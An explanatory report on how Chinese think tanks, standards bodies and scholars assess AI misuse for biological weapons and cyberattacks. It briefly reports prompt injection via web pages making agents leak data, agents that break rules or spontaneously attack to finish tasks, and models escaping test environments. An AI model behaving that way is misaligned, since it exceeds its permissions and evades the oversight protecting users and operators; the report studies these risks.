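# Chinese Expert Analyses of AI Misuse in Biology and Cyberattacks

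## Who writes these analyses and what they mean by misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The term excludes accidents and what specialists call loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own against its operators' wishes. Much expert writing on misuse, in China as elsewhere, concerns the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

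Chinese institutions have published on AI misuse since at least November 2023, when the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, included AI-assisted cyberattacks in a survey of the risks of large AI models. By 2026, several Chinese organisations were testing whether models could assist such attacks.

In late 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government AI safety institute to test advanced models. China has spread this work over many institutions. In February 2025 some of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represents China in international talks and showed few signs of testing models itself. Its member institutions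 and a few outsiders do the testing, and their ties to the state vary a good deal.

### Government committees and think tanks

The body closest to regulation is TC260, the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee 260. It belongs to China's national standards body, but its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). He is listed as chairman in an agenda for a March 2026 meeting published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The CAC is the country's main online censorship office and its leading AI regulator. Companies need its review before they offer a generative AI product to the public, and a TC260 standard sets out the testing they must do first, as Elmgren and Guest (2024) explain in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. TC260 also publishes voluntary frameworks that classify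 AI risks, including misuse.

In March 2026 the committee created a working group for AI alone, chaired by Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* that the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team CNCERT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. So in several cases, the people who test models also write the testing rules.

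CNCERT handles cyber emergencies and publishes warnings and practical guidance. A 2018 reorganisation of Party and state bodies placed it under the Cyberspace Administration. In March 2026 it warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The warning covered malicious plugins and web pages with hidden instructions that could make the agent leak data. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. These warnings are mostly about attacks on AI systems, and only secondarily about attacks that use AI.

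CAICT is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view, and they contribute to policy and legislation. It has tested AI products since 2018, and by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations. It also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which helps recruit companies for the tests. Companies that take part receive a certificate and can show their score to customers. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added misuse in dangerous domains. Concordia AI noted, however, that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of what the new version includes.

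Most of the reported results are anonymous, as the translator Jeffrey Ding pointed out in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An examiner with this relationship to industry gets wide access to models, but probably has to accept limits on what it can publish in return.

### Laboratories and universities

The Shanghai municipal government funds the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the national government may too. When the city unveiled it in 2020, its stated purpose was to support China's AI industry and produce original research, not to work on safety. It has still become one of the main Chinese sources on misuse. SALAD-Bench, its 2024 set of test questions, covers biological and chemical harm as well as cyberattacks. In 2025 the laboratory began to publish technical reports on the risks of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of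 their time. It influences policy through the posts its people hold. Besides Zhou's post at TC260, the laboratory holds a vice-chair on an expert committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association.

The other vice-chair belongs to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund. BAAI runs a testing platform called FlagEval, but its larger contribution is probably bringing people together. It hosts one of China's main AI conferences and co-hosted a Beijing meeting of Chinese and Western scientists who warned of catastrophic risks from misuse and loss of control.

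Both laboratories build and test models, and other organizations test the models they build. When CAICT ran the first round of its benchmark in early 2024, the eight models tested included InternLM from the Shanghai laboratory and AquilaChat2 from BAAI. BAAI had also helped CAICT publish the wider testing platform that includes the benchmark. An outsider who sees only anonymous results cannot check whether anyone adjusted a score, though none of this shows that anyone did.

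Universities are somewhat further from government but still have ties to it. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and academics often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, as Singer and colleagues describe. For example, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). AI governance is one of the center's four research areas, and its best-known work in that area is a long-running dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington on AI and national security. Participants have drawn up a shared glossary of AI terms and proposed topics for official talks between the Chinese and US governments. CISS produces policy arguments and, unlike CAICT, does not test models.

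The Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy is part of Tianjin University, which answers to the Ministry of Education. Unlike most other authors covered here, its specialists know more about pathogens and laboratories than about AI. The centre worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a global network of science academies to write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. China put the guidelines forward at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention.

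### How independent is independent?

SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference profile of Concordia AI's founder, describes the organisation as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It does not belong to any ministry, city or university. Tse was previously an investment banker. Concordia AI publishes newsletters and an annual survey of AI safety in China, and runs a monitoring platform that scores models with a Risk Index, which combines dangerous capability with safeguards. It presents the platform as an effort to evaluate safety independently, and launched the second version in July 2026.

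Concordia AI has an unusually international audience. It briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, on its first survey, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). One of its managers, Kwan Yee Ng, has handled its work with the United Nations and the global AI summits and helped write the international scientific report on advanced AI, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

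At home, however, Concordia works alongside the state institutions it writes about. It collected examples of good risk management with CAICT and co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with CISS and several Western institutes. Its closest tie is to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two jointly wrote the 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets limits for dangerous capabilities. A companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025), applied that framework to actual models. Its author list appears under the laboratory's name and includes Yawen Duan, and Concordia's newsletter names Duan Yawen as Concordia's AI safety research manager.

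Here, "state-affiliated" means that an organisation belongs to a Chinese government body, is funded by one, or answers to one. "Independent" means that none of these apply, though the organisation may still share projects and staff with such bodies. The labels mark positions on a scale. CAICT is part of a ministry, the Shanghai laboratory is publicly funded but publishes like a research institute, and Concordia is outside government but co-writes with people inside it.

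Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory began from a common framework, so if both find that a certain kind of model is dangerous, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same finding from two groups with no contact. It is still some evidence, because each runs its own tests and a shared definition of danger does not determine the results.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. Concordia AI follows the usual English distinction, in which AI safety concerns harm that AI systems might do, through accidents or misuse, and AI security concerns attacks on the AI systems themselves, such as the theft of a model. Misuse blurs this distinction even in English, because an AI-assisted cyberattack is both a harm from AI and a security problem for the victim.

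TC260's new working group is called "AI Safety" in Concordia's newsletter and "AI Security" in the agenda from SESEC, so readers could mistake it for two groups. Ding avoids this problem by writing "safety/security" throughout, which is awkward but accurate.

*Anquan* also has a political sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The standard puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of 31 risks. Alex Colville, who wrote the article, concludes that when Chinese companies pledge "AI safety" they probably mean a Party-led programme that puts political security first. FlagEval gives this some support, since its "safety and values" section checks whether a model produces content useful for cyberattacks and whether it harms the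 national image.

Colville is right that the shared word "safety" has misled some Western readers. But the article's evidence comes from the regulator's standards and from chatbots' answers about Uyghur culture and Taiwan, so it has little bearing on whether a separate Chinese test of biological knowledge is sound. SALAD-Bench has questions about biological and chemical harm in terms that a British or American tester would recognise. It makes sense to check the questions in each test, since a model could pass one "safety" evaluation by avoiding a banned political topic and another by declining to help with a toxin.

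### Capability, refusal and gain

Every analysis of misuse rests on a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what resources, by what route, and what AI would add. AI's contribution is called uplift, which is how much an AI system improves an attacker's chance of success compared with not having it. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook, even if its answers look alarming.

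Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Someone who designs vaccines needs to know how a virus enters cells, and a company that defends its network needs to find the same software flaws as an intruder. Developers therefore cannot simply remove everything dangerous. They rely on safeguards to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who has access.

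Three questions follow, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. What can the model do?
2. Does it refuse to do it for someone with harmful aims?
3. Do real attackers gain from it?

Some tests measure a model's knowledge or skill. Refusals can hide this ability, because a refusal to discuss a pathogen doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Testers also send harmful requests and measure the refusal rate, which is the share the model declines.

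CAICT's 2024 benchmark reported a "responsibility score", the share of questions that a model answered accurately and appropriately, and a "safety score", which also counted refusals as successes. A model that refused every question would get zero on the first and full marks on the second, and neither score would measure whether it could help build a weapon.

The second question is harder still for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Several leading Chinese developers release models this way. Users can run them outside the developer's app or online service, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains, so that service's filters and account checks no longer apply. Users can also retrain them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that a developer cannot contain a model after releasing it. A refusal rate measured on the released version may therefore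 not apply to the version that someone determined to misuse the model is using a week later.

Answering the third question requires evidence from people. Researchers can compare how well volunteers do with and without AI on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, or investigate an actual attack to see what AI contributed. Exam-style tests cannot settle the question, because a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a competent hacker may already have working tools. A model could therefore score highly on the first question and badly on the second, and still make little difference to what attackers achieve. Conversely, a modest model might make a great difference to a novice who had no other help.

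## Which misuse risks official Chinese documents name

Official documents are evidence of which dangers Chinese officials have agreed to put in writing and what sort of attacker they have in mind. The documents seldom contain test results, so they cannot establish how much an AI model helps an attacker. The longest record of these official views is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024.

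In official English translations of these documents, "misuse" may mean an honest mistake. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) distinguishes *wuyong* (误用), using a system wrongly, from *lanyong* (滥用), abusing it, and *eyong* (恶用), using it with malicious intent. The official English text of the framework's first version has a similar trio, "misuse, abuse, and malicious use". Officials who mean deliberate harm often pair *lanyong* with *eyong*.

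### Weapons knowledge, from non-experts to terrorists

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) includes a clause on dual-use technologies, which warns that AI could endanger national, economic and public health security by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The list omits radiological weapons, the R in CBRN.

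The drafters' claim about uplift is very broad. It covers the design, acquisition and use of weapons, and they gave no evidence on any of these. A model that answers questions can plausibly help someone design a weapon, but it is harder to see how it would help as much with getting the materials.

TC260 was more specific about remedies. It said developers should keep sensitive data on weapons of mass destruction out of training, and providers should remove features that could be abused and restrict each system to its intended scope. It also wanted better ways to trace the end use of AI systems, so that nobody could use them to make such weapons. Tracing end use resembles export control, where a seller has to know the buyer. It could work for an online service with registered accounts, but hardly at all for an open-weight model.

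On 15 September 2025 the committee released version 2.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it kept the structure of the first version but refined the risk categories and added principles for grading risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the new version's clause on weapons, which warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields. "Loss of control" here has the unusual sense of dangerous knowledge escaping the people who guard it.

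Version 2.0 is also more specific about the attacker and the route. It replaces the 2024 text's "non-experts" with "extremist groups and terrorists", who might acquire the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation. Here, software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model to use in its answer.

Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 again tells developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, in nearly the same words as the 2024 version. Filtering would leave a model less able to interpret any such material it found, but it does not block the new route that version 2.0 describes, because a model with a search tool can read documents that were never in its training data.

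Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, call the 2025 clause perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that AI models are trained on dual-use knowledge. They also quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates in version 2.0. Both judgements seem fair, though the framework had mentioned biological weapons from the start.

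The text also became more concrete about open-weight models. Version 2.0 noted that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer found that unsatisfying. Version 3.0 explains that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can send a fix to every copy. The same paragraph also lists faults of closed models, including opaque rules and mechanisms that outsiders struggle to audit, so TC260 evidently does not regard keeping models closed as the obvious answer.

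### Cyberattack moves to the front

TC260's 2024 framework covers cyberattacks in two clauses. One covers everyday hacking, such as finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks and tricking people into giving access. The dual-use clause covers the most serious kind of AI-assisted hacking, cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws across a wide range of targets, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

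The remedies were limited by comparison. Under the heading for cyberspace risks, TC260 recommended protecting a running model from tampering and preventing unlawful output of personal or important data. Neither measure would hinder someone who uses an untampered model to write malicious code. Only the general advice to remove features open to abuse came close to addressing that misuse.

Version 3.0, from 2026, brings the subject into the preface, which opens with the progress of AI agents. The first danger it describes is a sharp increase in the automation, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks, which could overturn the existing balance between attackers and defenders. The document then covers three cybersecurity risks under a separate heading.

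**Attack capability spreads.** TC260 says attackers can use AI to carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and may even build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. It expects larger and longer campaigns that are harder to notice. In 2024, the committee described AI as helping with separate tasks such as phishing or password cracking. It now describes AI handling those tasks itself once a person states an aim, which is a much larger claim about how much AI helps unskilled attackers.

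TC260 writes of a risk that cyber defences will suffer "structural" failure. Much conventional security software compares files and traffic with fixed rules and samples of known attacks, and it may have no sample to match if attackers use AI to change their methods as they go. TC260 adds that AI has developed unevenly, which upsets the balance of security capability in cyberspace. It doesn't specify whose balance it means, but presumably it has countries in mind as well as companies, since elsewhere in the framework it complains of foreign export controls on chips and software.

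**Agents may attack without being told to.** TC260 says that an agent with a legitimate task may break rules to complete it, and that it can "spontaneously" form an intention to attack and then carry the attack out. In a severe case, this could cause a widespread incident with no warning. A box in the text explains that developers give agents network access and permission to run programs and change files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and live monitoring are all inadequate, the agent can turn a stray line of reasoning into a real operation. Shortly before TC260 wrote this, models under test had broken out of their test environments.

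Only the spread of attack capability is strictly misuse. Weak defences make misuse more damaging, and an agent that breaks into a server to finish an innocent task has no malicious user behind it. The grouping makes sense for defenders, because a break-in can do the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. But some of the growth in the cyber section since 2024 reflects worry about loss of control rather than about hackers.

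Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave a similar reading in a state television interview, which appears on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He attributed the new version mainly to the arrival of agents, whose online actions can now have physical effects. The layout of the Chinese text supports his reading, as it has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents and a three-page one on grading risks of every kind.

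### A yardstick without legal force

None of the three versions is law. TC260 presented version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the drafters as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies working under the guidance of the CAC. Because so many groups drafted it, the text is good evidence of wording that officials and industry can both accept, but weaker evidence of what any one ministry would do.

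Still, Chinese companies have reasons to read the framework closely. Wen called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, even though compliance is voluntary. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. They point out that TC260 drafted a list of supporting standards only four months after version 1.0, and that ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

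A clause on biological weapons could stay in the AI Safety Governance Framework for years before it leads to a binding rule. Sheehan and Singer's example of standards already in effect is the labelling of AI-generated content, and they see control of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead exerts influence through TC260's yearly updates.

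In version 2.0, TC260 proposed grading a risk by the system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its application. Version 3.0 lists almost the same criteria, "application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of application", and leaves the list open. Measures should then match the grade.

These three factors suit ordinary products well. A chatbot that advises hospital patients deserves stricter treatment than one that recommends shoes, and a service with a hundred million users deserves more attention than one with a hundred. Setting and number of users are less useful for judging misuse risk, because an attacker needs only one copy of a capable model, and the setting it was built for hardly matters. Level of intelligence comes closest to measuring what a malicious user could achieve. A regulator who relied heavily on the other two factors might give a low grade to a little-used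 research model with extensive knowledge of viruses.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is meant mostly for a domestic audience rather than for foreign diplomats. TC260 released version 2.0 at China's cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and China took a different initiative to the United Nations the following week. The framework is therefore a somewhat better guide to what Chinese specialists believe than a text written for a summit would be.

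### Chemicals in the white paper, biology elsewhere

Documents from higher levels of government are less detailed. On 27 November 2025 the State Council Information Office, the central government's press office, published a white paper on arms control. The white paper describes the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent" and mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China held jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that it believes this is the first policy document released directly by the central government to single out the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals.

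The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber matters do not mention dangers from AI. TC260 had been writing about biological weapons for more than a year by then, so the omission is not good evidence that Beijing worries about AI in chemistry but not in biology. Concordia suggests that AI appears in the chemical section because the drafters wanted to publicize the workshop. The omission does suggest that AI-enabled biological risk had not yet become a standard part of China's arms control language.

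Experts went much further in the same month, when the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on global AI safety from one of its specialist committees. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 people contributed. The report described growing malicious use of AI in cyberattacks, possible misuse in the CBRN and missile fields, and a threat that might extend to "even human survival".

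Their proposals gave the United Nations the central role. They noted that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of frontier models, and asked for wider participation. Under the proposals, governments would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive weapons fields and share testing tools that could give early warning. They would also agree on emergency procedures, which might include suspending a dangerous experiment or halting the release of a model.

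The CAC organised the conference that gave this expert report a platform, so its officials probably know the report, but that does not make it their policy. A British academic helped lead the report, and Concordia found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety altogether.

The regulator warned about biology the following year. Its warning carries more weight than a conference committee's because it clears AI products for release. AI Safety in China reported the warning on 10 September 2026, four days before TC260 released version 3.0, under the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". "AIxBio" is specialist shorthand for the intersection of AI and biology.

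### A question about biological weapons

On 15 September 2026, the day after the framework came out, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about American technology executives who wanted to slow the development of frontier AI. The reporter also asked how China assesses the risk that someone could use AI to make biological weapons. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) printed the ministry's full reply in *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026).

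The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not mention biology. He said that China takes every kind of AI risk seriously, guards against abuse and malicious use, and had released a new governance framework the day before. He also said that solutions from a few countries or companies would not work, and that China supports a global system with the United Nations as the main channel.

This probably shows the limits of what a spokesman may say, rather than the lack of a government assessment of AI and biological weapons. The question tied biological risk to an American call for a slowdown, which the ministry had already dismissed as "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). A detailed answer about pathogens could have sounded like support for the American case. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS described the underlying suspicion to AFP, saying China is concerned that "security"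 may become a tool to restrict its technological development (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

Other senior figures spoke that month in equally general terms. On a visit to Washington, Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and said that AI must stay under human control. Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development.

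At the UN Security Council on 23 September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for firm action against terrorist organisations, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups that abuse AI, according to an opinion article by a Hangzhou academic, 杭州网's *高度警惕AI武器化风险* (2026). He also supported open-source AI and opposed exclusive "small circles" of countries. Fu was more specific about the attackers than TC260 had been in 2024, when it described them only as non-experts, but unlike TC260 he did not specify their weapons.

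Chinese officials seem less reluctant to discuss cyber risk in diplomacy. The head of China's spy agency warned in mid-September that AI could jeopardise national security, according to AFP, which linked the warning to the hacking ability of the best models. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund in the United States, told AFP that cyberattacks by agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Xu is an outside observer, but his view fits the prominence of agents in version 3.0. Officials may be more willing to discuss cyber risk because they can point to recent hacking by AI systems but to no comparable biological case.

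### How CAICT ranks the dangers

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tried to rank AI risks in a 58-page report of November 2025. According to Concordia's summary in AI Safety in China, CAICT assigns each risk a priority for governance based on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the relevant technology is.

| Priority | What CAICT puts there |
|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely risks that current systems already show; no specific example given |
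| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries: fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | AI self-awareness and loss of control: very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, and risks with no physical threat so far or a narrow reach online |

CAICT's scheme ranks a chatbot that leaks data above a possible catastrophe. Multiplying the size of each harm by its probability might reverse that order, because a large enough harm can outweigh a small chance. Two of CAICT's variables, likelihood and technological maturity, largely overlap because immature technology is unlikely to do much harm soon, so the scheme marks down distant dangers twice. This may be a reasonable way to set a regulator's priorities for this year, but it suits dangers that give early warning better than those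 that first appear as a disaster. CAICT partly acknowledges this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

The report does not discuss CBRN weapons, so they are not in its ranking. CAICT's "frontier risks" category covers models that resist alignment (efforts to make them follow human intentions) and models that develop self-awareness, but not misuse. By the table's logic, an AI-assisted biological attack would probably rank near loss of control, with very high severity and low near-term likelihood, unless CAICT judged the technology to be mature, which it did not do.

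Concordia found the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of CBRN risks. CAICT may have lacked data, since the report includes its tests of 15 open-source coding models for cyberattack misuse and it had no equivalent results for biology. The intended audience may also be a reason. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), apparently the published edition, promises industry an overall framework for action in its preface, and most companies have little to do with pathogens. Three months later, CAICT's benchmark included biological misuse.

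CAICT also wrote that Chinese and foreign safety tests use overlapping methods, but that foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT is itself a tester and has no obvious motive to play down its own field, so the remark deserves some trust. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's questions on biological and chemical harm are an exception to this tendency.

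If CAICT is right, most Chinese tests in late 2025 did not target the weapons risks that TC260 had been describing since 2024. Officials still saw gaps ten months later. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, described them in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. He said China urgently needed routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of the state research academy that helped draft version 3.0, said companies were meant to assess their own systems, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks.

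## Scholars' arguments about terrorists, criminals and biological weapons

Chinese officials name terrorists and criminals as likely misusers of AI, but they seldom explain how such people would use a chatbot to carry out an attack. Several Chinese academics have tried to. The fullest attempt is *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*, a collection of six essays that Tsinghua's CISS published in March 2026. Non-state actors are people and groups who do not act for a government, from armed organisations to lone extremists.

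The collection came out of talks with foreign experts. CISS had discussed the subject in Munich in February with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation body. Two contributors, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, had published their essays in English on the Brookings website in January, as replies to the American analyst Kyle Chan. Chan had argued in *AI risks from non-state actors* that AI could help unsophisticated groups develop biological or chemical weapons "at an expert level". Both said they broadly agreed, though Qi added conditions that make the claim considerably weaker.

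| Author | Attacker | Route to harm | What AI adds | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Chuanying, Tongji University | Anyone who can use open models or paid online services | Cyberattack, disinformation, biological and nuclear weapons, sabotage of military AI | Automation, evasion of defences, cheap expertise | None cited | Binding global convention, joint testing of models |
| Xiao Qian, CISS | Lone extremists and criminal groups without a proper laboratory | Cyberattack, disinformation, CBRN weapons, autonomous systems | Condensed expertise, scattered facts joined together | International AI Safety Report, OpenAI and RAND tests | Release rules that depend on a model's capabilities |
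| Sun Chenghao, CISS | Terrorist organisations and individual extremists | Propaganda, radicalisation by chatbot, attack planning | Scale, translation, near-expert advice | Actual cases, mostly from Western research | Shared intelligence, export controls, checks on cloud customers |
| Li Qiang, China University of Political Science and Law | Terrorists, armed groups, hackers, even companies and universities | Mostly attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data | Easier access to harmful knowledge, easier forgery | Chinese laws, technical reports and company practice | Oversight by government, companies, industry bodies and the public |
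| Qi Haotian, Peking University | Networks of malicious groups | AI combined with weak oversight, for example of laboratories | Skill, speed, scale, concealment | None cited | Small technical steps between China and the United States |
| Zheng Lefeng, CISS | Hackers, terrorists and criminals | Cyberattack, biological and nuclear risks, autonomous weapons | Cheap capability that spreads easily | Comparison with nuclear non-proliferation | Revived US-China talks, shared red lines, UN action |

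### Amateurs and experts

Most of the essays concern attackers with little skill. Lu adds that such people would turn to AI because an attack that nobody can trace has few consequences for the attacker. He argues that the victims suffer the damage and cannot retaliate. He expects attackers who feel safe from punishment to try things that governments avoid in order to protect their reputations.

This fits extortion and fraud well, but terrorism less well, because terrorists often want people to know who carried out an attack, as in Sun's leading example. After the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader read a statement about the attack.

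Li Qiang defines non-state actors broadly enough to include companies and universities, and he also writes that non-state actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly. By that definition, the claim would cover Tencent and Alibaba, whose safety measures he later presents as part of the solution. He probably had armed groups in mind when he wrote that non-state actors can hardly ever use AI responsibly.

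*Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* describes a much more capable attacker. The 2025 statement, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), has more than 40 signatories, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University's biosafety centre and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

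The signatories agreed that AI is likely to lower the barriers for malicious people who lack knowledge, and that it could help design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones, increasing the worst harm anyone could cause. They thought this might be feasible within a few years if developers did not build adequate guardrails, though they called the timeline uncertain. AI could also weaken defences, for instance by helping an attacker evade disease surveillance or the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. One scenario they considered especially damaging involves "a sophisticated malicious actor" and a newly designed pathogen.

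The Chinese signatories come from computer science, AI ethics, synthetic biology and an independent safety organisation, so the concern extends beyond one discipline. However, they signed as individuals, and the statement asks for governance mechanisms and technical guardrails in general terms, which are easier to agree on than what each party should give up.

The type of attacker matters for policy. A chatbot that refuses to explain virology might stop an amateur, but it would barely slow a trained virologist, who already knows the basics and would get more help from a specialised design tool.

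### The evidence about novices

Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, makes the most careful case that AI could help amateurs with weapons. She begins with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would substantially help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because poor tests would also fail to rule out such help.

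Xiao next cites the tests that OpenAI and outside experts ran on GPT-4 in 2023. The testers asked the model increasingly detailed questions about chemistry, without giving it secret data or asking for a new weapon. When it had no safeguards, the model helped non-specialists understand complex processes faster than an ordinary search would have. Xiao sees the danger in how a model combines scattered public facts.

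She then turns to *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a RAND paper by two American researchers. Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that three 2024 models could accurately guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. As Xiao describes it, the test consisted of conversations with the models, so it measured capability rather than uplift.

Xiao acknowledges that the international report mostly describes potential pathways, not attacks that have happened, and that evidence of misuse is still at an early stage.

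Sun cites actual cases, but they concern persuasion and planning. He reports that Islamic State's media arm issued guidance on the safe use of generative AI in 2023, and that police in Europe and the United States found that teenage attackers had used AI to write manifestos or organise their ideas. He also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot girlfriend. Sun says the chatbot finally pushed him to violence. The conversations show that it encouraged Chail, but not that he would have abandoned the attempt without it. The chatbot also predated ChatGPT, so the case is weak evidence about the "high-capability" models in Sun's title.

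Sun himself calls terrorists' use of language models scattered and experimental, and says it has not fundamentally changed terrorism. His weakest support is for the claim that language models erode the information barriers around weapons of mass destruction, for which he cites a British article whose title is about autonomous weapons.

### Is practical skill the real barrier?

The main objection to these arguments is that lack of information is not what stops most would-be bioterrorists. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and often cannot write it down. A beginner may follow every written step and still fail without knowing why. If a lack of this skill is the main obstacle, a better explanation does not help much.

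Brent and McKelvey dispute the premise. They list "elements of success" in developing biological weapons and argue that language models can describe them, including how to perform technical procedures. They may well be right that scientists underestimate how much of their craft can be put into words, but it would take a further experiment to show that a beginner could do the work after reading such a description.

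Xiao accepts their result. She concedes, however, that a model can help with planning but cannot carry out or verify a real synthesis, and that no group will acquire a new weapon overnight. She makes only the defensible claim that models lower the barrier, and she cannot say by how much.

Qi's answer is the most convincing in the collection. He argues that AI design tools become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, cross-border access to materials and the spread of tacit knowledge online. He calls this "contextual risk", as opposed to the risk from a model's capability alone. He sees practical skill as still a barrier, but one that can weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. Qi cites no evidence and does not say which of his conditions already hold. Researchers could still test his claim, which implies, for example, that the same model is more dangerous where laboratory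 oversight is lax than where it is strict.

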